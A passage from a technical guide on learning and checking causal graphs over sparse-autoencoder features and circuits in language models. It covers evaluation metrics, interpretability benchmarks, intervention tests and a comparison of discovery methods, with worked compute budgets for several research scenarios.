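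The structural intervention distance (SID), introduced by Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph leads to a wrong estimate of the first variable's effect on the second. Each effect is estimated by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the learned graph. Suppose the learned graph for the three-feature example lacks A → B but has the other two arrows. Its SHD is 1 because one edge is missing. B has no parents in this graph, so a researcher would regress C on B alone and get 0.9 instead of 0.5. Regressing A on B alone would also show an effect of B on A that doesn't exist, so the SID is 2.

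Extra arrows that respect the true order do not increase the SID, because adjusting for additional earlier variables does not bias the estimate. A model graph with every arrow that the layers allow would therefore have a perfect SID of zero. The SID is more useful for data graphs, but even there it should be reported with precision.

### Networks with known circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, including those used to test CircuitLasso. Most of the circuits come from short programs that a compiler called Tracr can turn into a transformer. The compiled networks are unrealistic, with mostly zero weights, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to follow the same programs.

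They assigned each step of a program to particular attention heads or MLP layers. During training, they copied a component's activation from one input into the run on another, made the matching swap in the program, and trained the network to give the program's output. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. In the trained models, swapping activations outside the circuit had little effect, but setting them to zero sometimes had an effect. Even a circuit built in by training is therefore exact only for the kind of intervention used in that training.

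On 16 of these models, ACDC ranked true edges above false ones better than the other methods tested, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues deliberately left SAEs out of InterpBench. Each model performs a single task and has too few features to crowd into overlapping directions, the problem SAEs are designed to solve. Good results on InterpBench are therefore evidence that a method can find connections between heads and layers, but not that it can find connections between SAE features.

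A researcher can partly fill this gap with a simulated table. One way is to keep the real columns for the earliest layer and generate the later ones from them, using known sparse equations that end in a ReLU and give a share of zeros similar to the real data. The researcher can then delete some columns and add near-duplicates before running the method. This tests the discovery step under realistic conditions, but not whether the SAE found the right features.

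### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

For most networks nobody knows the true graph, so circuit researchers instead measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define circuit faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures the behaviour, usually by how much higher the model scores the right answer than an alternative. m(circuit) is the value of m after replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt, and m(nothing) is the value after replacing all of the model's activations. If m is 4 for the model, 1 for nothing and 3.4 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8.

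Completeness is the converse requirement, that the circuit contains everything the model uses. A simple test is to remove the circuit and measure the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be near zero. In the earlier example, E = min(1, D₁ + D₂), with both D features at 1. A circuit containing only D₁ is faithful because it reproduces E perfectly, but it is incomplete because D₂ keeps E at 1 when D₁ is removed.

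The circuit track of *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit, in the style of InterpBench, and measured how well each method ranked the model's edges using AUROC, the probability that a true edge ranks above a false one.

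| Method | CMD on GPT-2 Small | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Both columns are for indirect object identification, but on different models. The four methods have almost the same CMD but differ widely in how well they rank true edges. Exact patching has the best CMD but ranks true edges worse than the random control. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples hurt its performance, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

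EAP-IG did best overall in the original comparison. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP had the lowest CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which combining several attribution methods gave the best CPR. Filtering out unstable edges with the bootstrap improved CMD, which suggests that edge frequencies are useful for building a graph as well as checking it.

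High faithfulness does not confirm individual edges. Tests that remove only nodes can't check them, because the network still uses all its connections between the remaining nodes, whichever arrows the researcher drew. Tests that remove edges are better, but different sets of edges can pass them equally well. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of EAP on a Llama model that had to complete a range of years. Five of the resulting circuits each disagreed with the full model on 20 percent of prompts, but their Jaccard overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

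MIB tests SAE features only in a separate track about locating concepts. In that track, a method selects features that should carry a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The test copies the values of those features from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. On easy science questions, for example, features in Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer 55 percent of the time for the position variable, averaged over layers, compared with 69 percent for neurons. This result gives reason for caution about using SAE features as nodes, but it doesn't test the arrows between them. Neither benchmark contains a known graph over SAE features. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also points out that such benchmarks test where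 a circuit is but not what its parts do.

### Predicting held-out interventions

The best evidence for a model graph is that it predicts the effects of interventions on the real network, using interventions that were not used to learn or tune the graph. A fair test samples from all the edges, not just the strongest, and includes pairs of features that the graph leaves unconnected. The researcher should draw the sample and set the minimum effect size before running any of the test interventions.

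Suppose a graph has 230 arrows among 64 features in known order. The researcher uses interventions to test 100 of the arrows and 400 of the 1,786 unconnected pairs. If 80 of the tested arrows have a real effect, precision is about 80 percent, so about 184 of the 230 arrows are right. If 20 of the tested unconnected pairs also have an effect, the graph has missed roughly 89 arrows, and recall is 184/273, or about 67 percent. Interventions can therefore provide estimates of precision and recall without a known graph, but estimating recall requires testing unconnected pairs as well as arrows.

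If the arrows stand for direct effects, the researcher needs to measure direct effects to check them. If the graph has weights, the researcher can also compare the total effects those weights imply with the measured total effects. A good measure of an effect is the change in the target's encoder score, divided by that score's standard deviation over ordinary prompts. When an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, 25 independent prompts are enough to estimate the mean to within about 10 percent.

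Each source feature also needs a matched control from the same layer that fires about as often and as strongly, correlates about as well with the target, and has no arrow to the target. If removing the control changes the target just as much as removing the source, the graph adds nothing to a table of correlations, even if every arrow passes the test.

For whole circuits, Li and Subramani use a control that removes a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in size and mix of types. Removing the circuit did more damage than this control in most cases. But for EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These components matter for nearly everything the model does. SAE feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were much more task-specific, about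 as specific as neuron circuits. A second control that removes the circuit for an unrelated behaviour is therefore worth including.

An average can also hide a consistent failure. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate the formula "(P and Q) or R". They tested whether one place in the network carries the final answer by copying its activations between inputs. The place carried only R, which equals the answer whenever "P and Q" is false, but the output still changed as predicted about 78 percent of the time. That result could be mistaken for evidence of a correct hypothesis with some noise.

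They discovered this by grouping inputs between which the swap worked in both directions, then training a classifier to find what distinguished the groups. The same approach works for an edge with an intermediate success rate. If the swap fails mainly on questions, or on one template, the graph should include the edge only for the other prompts.

### A certificate for untested interventions

Random tests spend many runs on interventions where all the plausible graphs agree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose a more economical procedure, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS):

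1. Collect all candidate causal models that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest allowed intervention on which two of them disagree, and run it on the real system.
3. Discard the candidates that the result contradicts.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

In the noiseless three-feature example, every pair of weights with a + 2b = 2 fits the table. Raising B by 1 raises C by b, so one intervention identifies both weights.

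The result is a certificate that, if the true model was among the candidates, every surviving candidate agrees with the system on every allowed intervention within the resource limit, including those nobody ran. For continuous variables, agreement means matching within a chosen tolerance. Survivors may still differ in ways that only an intervention that exceeds that limit would reveal, so the certificate doesn't identify a single graph.

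Khanzadeh and colleagues tested ISS on image networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines which of the other two is relevant, and the network classifies whether that digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. The interventions recoloured digits or swapped them.

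ISS needed 13.6 interventions per image on average, about an eighth as many as random probing. For the 96 percent of images where the true model was among the candidates, every certificate was correct. For the remaining images, 12 percent of the certificates were wrong.

In the more worrying case, every candidate placed the reading of the first digit in a unit that three networks bypassed. Setting this unit changed nothing in those networks, but the candidates all predicted the same effect, so ISS had no basis for testing it. When the allowed interventions included this unit and the cost limit was high, 97 percent of runs ended with a void certificate, without any warning from the procedure. Twenty random interventions refuted only 69 percent of these certificates.

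By their formula, it takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to detect, with probability 1 − β, a set of candidate graphs that is wrong on a share ρ of interventions. Detecting a 5 percent error share with 95 percent probability therefore takes about 60 checks. The candidates for a feature graph can also all be wrong, since influence can travel through the SAE's error or through features outside the table. Their networks were also unusually convenient because they had one unit for each digit. With SAE features, researchers would first have to find a list of candidate graphs short enough to search.

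### Evidence for a data graph

Confirming a data graph requires evidence about the world, which interventions on the network can't provide. Faller and colleagues note that randomised experiments are the gold standard for causal claims. For some concepts, researchers in another field may already have run one. If not, natural experiments and the order of events are the next best evidence. For example, weather records and airport logs could show whether delays follow storms at the same airport in the same season.

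An easier check is to replace the features with better measurements. Annotators label a sample of texts for storms, delays and power cuts without seeing the learned graph, and the researcher learns a new graph from their labels. If the edge between delays and power cuts disappears, it probably appeared in the first graph because the storm feature missed some storms. If the edge remains, errors in the storm feature probably didn't produce it, though both graphs could still be missing another common cause of delays and power cuts.

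Experts can draw a graph for comparison, provided they do so before seeing the learned one. The learned graph should agree with theirs more than random graphs with the same node degrees do. Repeating the analysis on a corpus from a different country or kind of publication shows which edges depend on how one group of people writes. Repeating it with a second language model is weaker evidence if both models learned from much the same text, because they may share its biases.

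## Choosing a method for a given case

Learning a graph with every method and running the checks above on each one is a lot of work, so it helps to know where to start. Published comparisons across families give limited guidance because nearly all use simulated tabular data. The researcher's question and how much access they have to the network usually matter more than any ranking of algorithms.

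### Comparisons across families

*Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 methods on more than 60,000 simulated datasets. The graphs had 5 to 50 variables, and each dataset had 100 or 1,000 rows. The standard version had nonlinear relations and Gaussian noise, which suits most of the methods. Each of the other versions broke one assumption, for instance by adding hidden common causes, measurement error or effects that cancel.

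In a comparison by Montagna and colleagues, PC and GES had worse F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) than random guessing on dense graphs with 20 variables, but did much better than random on small, sparse graphs. Three score-matching methods, SCORE, NoGAM and DAS, recovered a good part of the causal order even with hidden causes or heavy measurement error. The comparison favored methods with settings that cannot be tuned without the true graph, because the researchers gave these settings the best value for each dataset.

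This robustness helps little with a model graph, because it concerns the order of the variables, which the layers already provide. The researcher still has to choose the edges, and hidden common causes produced false edges no matter which method found the order.

Methods that fit neural networks to the data had limited accuracy in simulations, although they might seem better suited to activations. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested four of them (DCDI, DiBS, BayesDAG and SDCD) on the same simulated data, with the same kind of network and careful tuning. No method was best at every size. On graphs with 10 variables, more data did not consistently improve results, and DiBS stopped improving at around 800 rows. They conclude that every method gets more than half the edges wrong, though the F1 scores suggest better accuracy, with DiBS reaching 0.85 on 5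 variables and DCDI 0.73 on 30.

In a more telling experiment, Olko and colleagues scored every possible DAG on five variables instead of searching. They trained separate networks for each variable with each possible set of parents, using networks of the same form as the functions that generated the data. With 8,000 rows, this procedure found the right equivalence class for only 35 of 90 datasets. It failed mostly on datasets with very weak dependences, so a better optimiser would not solve the problem. The researchers used only observational data and suggest that interventions might reduce the reliance on faithfulness.

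*A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tests PC, GES, LiNGAM, NOTEARS and DAGMA on simulated brain scans in which one or two outside variables, such as age, change the volume of chosen brain regions. The study simulated 1,000 people for each of three causal structures, measured 32 regions per scan, and forbade arrows between regions. The three true graphs have five edges in total, and the table adds up the errors over all three.

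| Method | True edges found | False edges | Total SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 5 | 34 | 34 |
| GES | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| LiNGAM | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| NOTEARS | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DAGMA | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Libert-Scott and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and DAGMA produce the sparsest and most accurate graphs. They do among these five methods, but DAGMA is only as accurate as an empty graph, and NOTEARS beats the empty graph by one edge. The cut-offs were also hard to compare, because PC and GES kept any edge that appeared in more than half of 100 bootstrap samples, which even a weak effect can do, while the others needed an edge weight above 0.5. Some of PC's false edges may also describe real effects. The skull has a fixed volume, so when one brain region grows, its neighbours shrink, and a graph that forbids arrows between regions can only show this as an arrow from the outside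 variable to the neighbour.

None of these three comparisons let the methods intervene. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) did so in simulated chain reactions, where one object sets off another. On synthetic causal models, the error in the skeleton fell exponentially with the number of interventions per object.

### How far this carries over to activations

No published study appears to compare PC, GES, continuous optimisation, ordered regression and intervention on the same SAE features. The closest is the InterpBench test by Yin and colleagues, but it doesn't use SAE features or include PC, GES or NOTEARS.

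Rankings of methods on simulated data are unlikely to carry over to neural activations. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of methods, warns that relative performance can change substantially with the data-generating process. Activations differ greatly from the usual simulations, since they have no independent noise, their rows are grouped by prompt, and most of their values are zero. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) notes that mixing binary and continuous variables causes trouble for several families. For instance, additive noise has no clear meaning for a binary cause. An SAE feature combines binary and continuous behavior in a single column.

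The methods' failures are a better guide to how they will do on learned features than their rankings are. If an exhaustive search with the right functions and 8,000 independent rows gets most five-variable graphs wrong, we shouldn't expect an unaided search to recover a 64-feature graph from a few hundred prompts. The brain-scan case also closely resembles a TopK dictionary, where the fixed number of active features constrains the columns much as the skull constrains the brain regions.

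### Eight questions

These questions are in the order in which they usually rule methods out.

1. Is it a model graph or a data graph? For a model graph, the layer order and interventions are available, and the next three questions decide most of the choice. For a data graph, neither helps, so the researcher can go straight to the number of features.

2. Can the researcher run and edit the network? If so, intervention should be the main method and everything else a way of saving effort. Someone who has only a saved table of activations has to use regression along the layers, and should describe the result as a set of predictions about interventions.

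3. Is the order known? It is for features in different layers. Features in the same layer have no arrows between them in a model graph, so there is nothing to learn. In a data graph, dates or well-established facts can sometimes supply part of the order.

4. How many features are there? With up to a few hundred, ablating each one is affordable. With thousands, a cheaper method has to narrow them down first. Without interventions, PC and GES can handle dozens to a few hundred features, and only ordered regression comes near a full dictionary.

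5. Are any features nearly determined by others? If so, the researcher should intervene or merge the duplicates within each layer. Where neither is possible, GES tends to lose fewer edges than PC. FCI and LiNGAM are poor choices here.

6. Are common causes missing from the table? They almost always are. Interventions are unaffected. For observational methods, FCI shows which edges a hidden cause could explain. Selection can have a similar effect. Kong and colleagues argue that wheels and handlebars depend on each other because images contain only coherent bicycles, which requires neither an arrow between them nor a common cause.

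7. Is a false edge or a missed edge worse? On a shortlist for later interventions, a false edge wastes one experiment, while a missed edge may never get a test, so a lenient threshold makes sense. For a published claim about how a model works, false edges do more harm. The threshold usually matters more here than the choice of family.

8. Is an equivalence class enough? It is if the researcher only wants to know which concepts are directly related. If the direction matters, it has to come from outside knowledge, an experiment, or an assumption the researcher has tested, such as LiNGAM's independent residuals. A directed graph from NOTEARS doesn't settle it.

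The answers belong in the write-up because they are the assumptions the graph depends on. In a 2026 *Position* paper, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu examined 10 interpretability papers that make causal claims and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so this result is not an estimate for the whole field, but a second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections.

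### The methods side by side

The sizes below are rough guides for sparse graphs on ordinary hardware.

| Method | Needs | Returns | Practical size | Main failure on activations | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Faithfulness, no hidden causes, a suitable test | CPDAG | About 100 features | Deletes edges around near-duplicates | causal-learn, pcalg, gCastle |
| GES and variants | Faithfulness, no hidden causes, a suitable score | CPDAG | A few hundred | Adds edges for hidden causes and bent responses | causal-learn, pgmpy, Tetrad |
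| FCI | Faithfulness, a suitable test | PAG | A few dozen | Leaves many edge ends open | causal-learn, pcalg, Tetrad |
| NOTEARS, DAGMA | A meaningful scale, no hidden causes | Weighted DAG | About 1,000 | Directions follow variance | notears, dagma, gCastle |
| DirectLiNGAM | Linear relations, independent non-Gaussian noise | Weighted DAG | A few dozen | Residuals depend on the parents | lingam, gCastle |
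| Score matching | Smooth density, additive noise | DAG | A few dozen | Spike at zero | DoDiscover |
| Regression along the layers | Known order, many prompts | Weighted arrows | Thousands per layer | Credits the wrong near-duplicate | Any Lasso solver, such as scikit-learn's |
| Gradient attribution | The network's weights, a chosen outcome | Estimated effects | Full dictionaries | Misses saturated responses | PyTorch, nnsight |
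| Single-feature intervention | A network one can run and edit | Measured effects | Hundreds of features | Misses features with backups | TransformerLens, nnsight |
| Attribution graphs | Trained transcoders | Graph for one prompt | Full dictionaries | Doesn't explain where heads attend | circuit-tracer |

Most of these packages accept a list of forbidden arrows, so a researcher can impose the layer order without writing a new algorithm. Libert-Scott and colleagues used such options to rule out arrows between brain regions in PC, GES, LiNGAM and DAGMA. The NOTEARS package had no such option, so they bounded the weights during optimisation.

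Default settings are worth checking before the first run. PC in causal-learn uses Fisher's z test by default, which assumes Gaussian data. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) ran the package's PC and GES with default settings as baselines for a new method. One of its two benchmarks was the Asia network, whose eight variables are all binary. A weak result for PC under those conditions may be due more to the test than to the algorithm.

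### Case 1: 40 features across layers and 500 prompts

Suppose a researcher has picked 40 features from several layers of a small open model because they seem to matter for one behaviour, and has 500 prompts that show it. They want a model graph and can edit the network, so they should intervene.

Ablating each of the 40 features on each of the 500 prompts takes 20,000 forward passes, plus 500 without ablation for comparison. If the hardware handles 50 prompts a second, this takes about seven minutes. Each run is needed only once because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, the prompt and the intervention determine the result.

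These runs give total effects. Measuring direct effects takes about as much compute again if the researcher changes the source feature and then, at each later layer, reads the encoder scores of the listed features before resetting those features to their normal values. The resets keep the change from spreading through the listed features, so each score shows only a direct effect. One pass therefore gives the direct effects of one source on all its possible targets for one prompt.

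Testing pairs takes the most compute. Forty features form 780 pairs, which is also the largest number of arrows a known order allows. Removing both members of every pair on all 500 prompts takes 390,000 passes, or a little over two hours at the same speed. This is worth doing because it reveals redundant features, which single ablations miss. A hundred prompts would often be enough to find the pairs that matter, and would reduce the total to 78,000 passes.

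PC would add nothing to this graph. However, the 500 normal runs already contain a table of activations, so the researcher could run PC, GES, DAGMA and ordered regression on it and see which comes closest to the measured effects. This small version of the comparison missing from the literature would take almost no extra work, and it would show which method to trust for screening a larger set of features from the same model.

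### Case 2: 20,000 features per layer

With 20,000 features in a layer and the same 500 prompts, ablating one feature at a time takes 10 million forward passes. At 50 passes a second, this takes about 56 hours for one layer and four weeks for twelve. A large model could easily be a hundred times slower.

Skipping inactive features can greatly reduce this. If 50 features are active on each token and a prompt has 20 tokens, at most 1,000 features are active anywhere in the prompt. Each layer then needs at most 500,000 passes, which take under three hours. For a small model with short prompts, this may make screening unnecessary. With prompts of several hundred tokens, most of the saving can disappear.

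Otherwise the researcher should screen first, using a method that suits the graph's purpose. Gradients are the obvious choice for explaining one outcome, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, because 500 backward passes cover the whole dictionary. They lose this advantage when the researcher wants every edge between two layers, because each of the 20,000 target features then needs its own backward pass on each prompt, which brings the total back to 10 million.

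For a general graph, regression takes less compute than ablation because a single normal pass records all the features. Running 100,000 ordinary prompts takes no more compute than ablating 200 features on 500 prompts. Regression needs the extra prompts because 500 rows are far too few to choose among 20,000 predictors. If regression selects one of several near-duplicate features, the whole group should go on to the next stage.

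If the screen leaves 200 features, ablating them on all 500 prompts takes 100,000 passes, or about 33 minutes. The researcher should also ablate a random sample of the rejected features, say 1,000 on 50 prompts each, which takes 50,000 passes. If none of the 1,000 has a sizeable effect, the screen has probably missed no more than about 60 of the 19,800 rejected features (at 95 percent confidence). If 20 do, the screen has missed around 400, and the shortlist needs to be longer.

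*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) used a similar two-stage design on GPT-2. It selected candidate edges on one set of prompts, some at random and others using several scores that take little compute, then tested them on held-out prompts by patching both ends of each edge. Of the 50 edges ranked highest by one score, 45 had effects that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The random edges are essential because a high success rate means little if most edges in the network would pass the same test.

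The time saved by a faster screen may not matter much. In the debiasing test on Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took just under two minutes to rank a layer's features, and SHIFT took about 15. Neither figure includes the time a person spent interpreting the selected features, so a researcher with one model and one task could reasonably choose the slower method if they trust it more.

### Case 3: 64 features of one layer and a question about concepts

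A researcher who wants to know how concepts in a body of text relate to each other, for example whether storms, delays and power cuts are directly linked, needs a data graph. The architecture doesn't determine the direction of the edges in this graph, so the realistic goal is an equivalence class of graphs.

The available compute should go toward running prompts. Collecting one row from each of 20,000 separate texts takes 20,000 normal passes, the same number as the single ablations in the first case. If two unrelated features are each active in 5 percent of texts, 20,000 texts will contain about 50 joint activations. The 300 texts that Meherab and colleagues used per graph would contain fewer than one on average.

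The larger table also allows a stricter significance level. At 0.1 percent, chance alone would produce about two false dependences among the 2,016 pairs in PC's first round, compared with about 100 at 5 percent, and a correlation of only 0.023 would still be statistically significant.

A reasonable plan is to merge duplicates, use the encoder's scores from before TopK, and run both PC-stable and GES on random halves of the texts. The main result is the set of edges that both methods find in most halves. Running FCI on the same table then shows which of these edges a hidden cause could explain. Many edges will probably have no direction, and the researcher should report them as undirected.

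Continuous optimisation would direct every edge, but the directions depend on the scale of the data, and the number of edges depends heavily on the penalty. When Meherab and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.02 to 0.1, their graphs shrank from more than 220 edges to fewer than 50.

Selection bias is a particular danger in a corpus. A newspaper may report a minor storm only if it delayed flights, and a short delay only if a storm caused it, so storms and delays are more strongly linked in print than in the world. More data from the same newspaper won't remove this bias, but one version of FCI allows for it. The researcher has to decide whether the graph should describe the events themselves or how newspapers report them.

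The best use of the remaining effort is to check the most interesting edges against human labels. Labelling 1,000 texts would take longer than all the computing, but it is the only step in this plan that tests the features themselves.

### When PC is still a sound choice

PC suits a data graph over a few dozen clearly distinct features when there are thousands of independent texts, each feature has few neighbours, and the conditional independence test is appropriate for the data. The results of Montagna and colleagues support this use. PC suits tables of human labels even better, because they have no SAE error and usually no near-duplicates.

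The remaining worry is the assumption that no common cause is missing. A researcher who cannot defend this assumption should also run FCI and give more weight to the edges that both algorithms support. If part of the causal order is known, tiered PC can use it.

For a model graph, PC makes sense only when the network is inaccessible and the only data available is a saved table of activations. Even then, regression that follows the layer order is usually better, with PC as a baseline.

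### When not to learn a causal graph

Many projects need only a list of features. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims in interpretability: explaining a behaviour, testing a hypothesis about it, and finding where to edit the model. It notes that an unordered set of relevant components is enough for some studies. For example, someone who wants to remove a gender bias from a classifier can ablate candidate features and measure the classifier's errors, and knowing the causal arrows between the features would not change which ones to remove.

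A graph is also unnecessary when the question is about one edge. Ablating the storm feature on 500 prompts and measuring the delay feature takes 1,000 passes, 500 with the ablation and 500 without, and answers the question better than an algorithm that also estimates thousands of other edges. Predicting a model's behaviour from its features doesn't need a causal graph either, because correlations are enough as long as the new text resembles the old.

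For single neurons, the architecture is already the causal graph, as Bleher notes. Learning the graph from data is useful only if the researcher wants to know something more, such as which connections have a strong effect on a particular kind of text.

Sometimes the data can't support any causal discovery method. If most features have no match after the SAE is retrained, the nodes are in doubt, and arrows between them mean little. Arrows also mean little in a data graph learned from a few hundred prompts with no labels or outside evidence to check it against. A table of correlations, or a grouping of features that tend to fire together, describes such data without making untestable causal claims.
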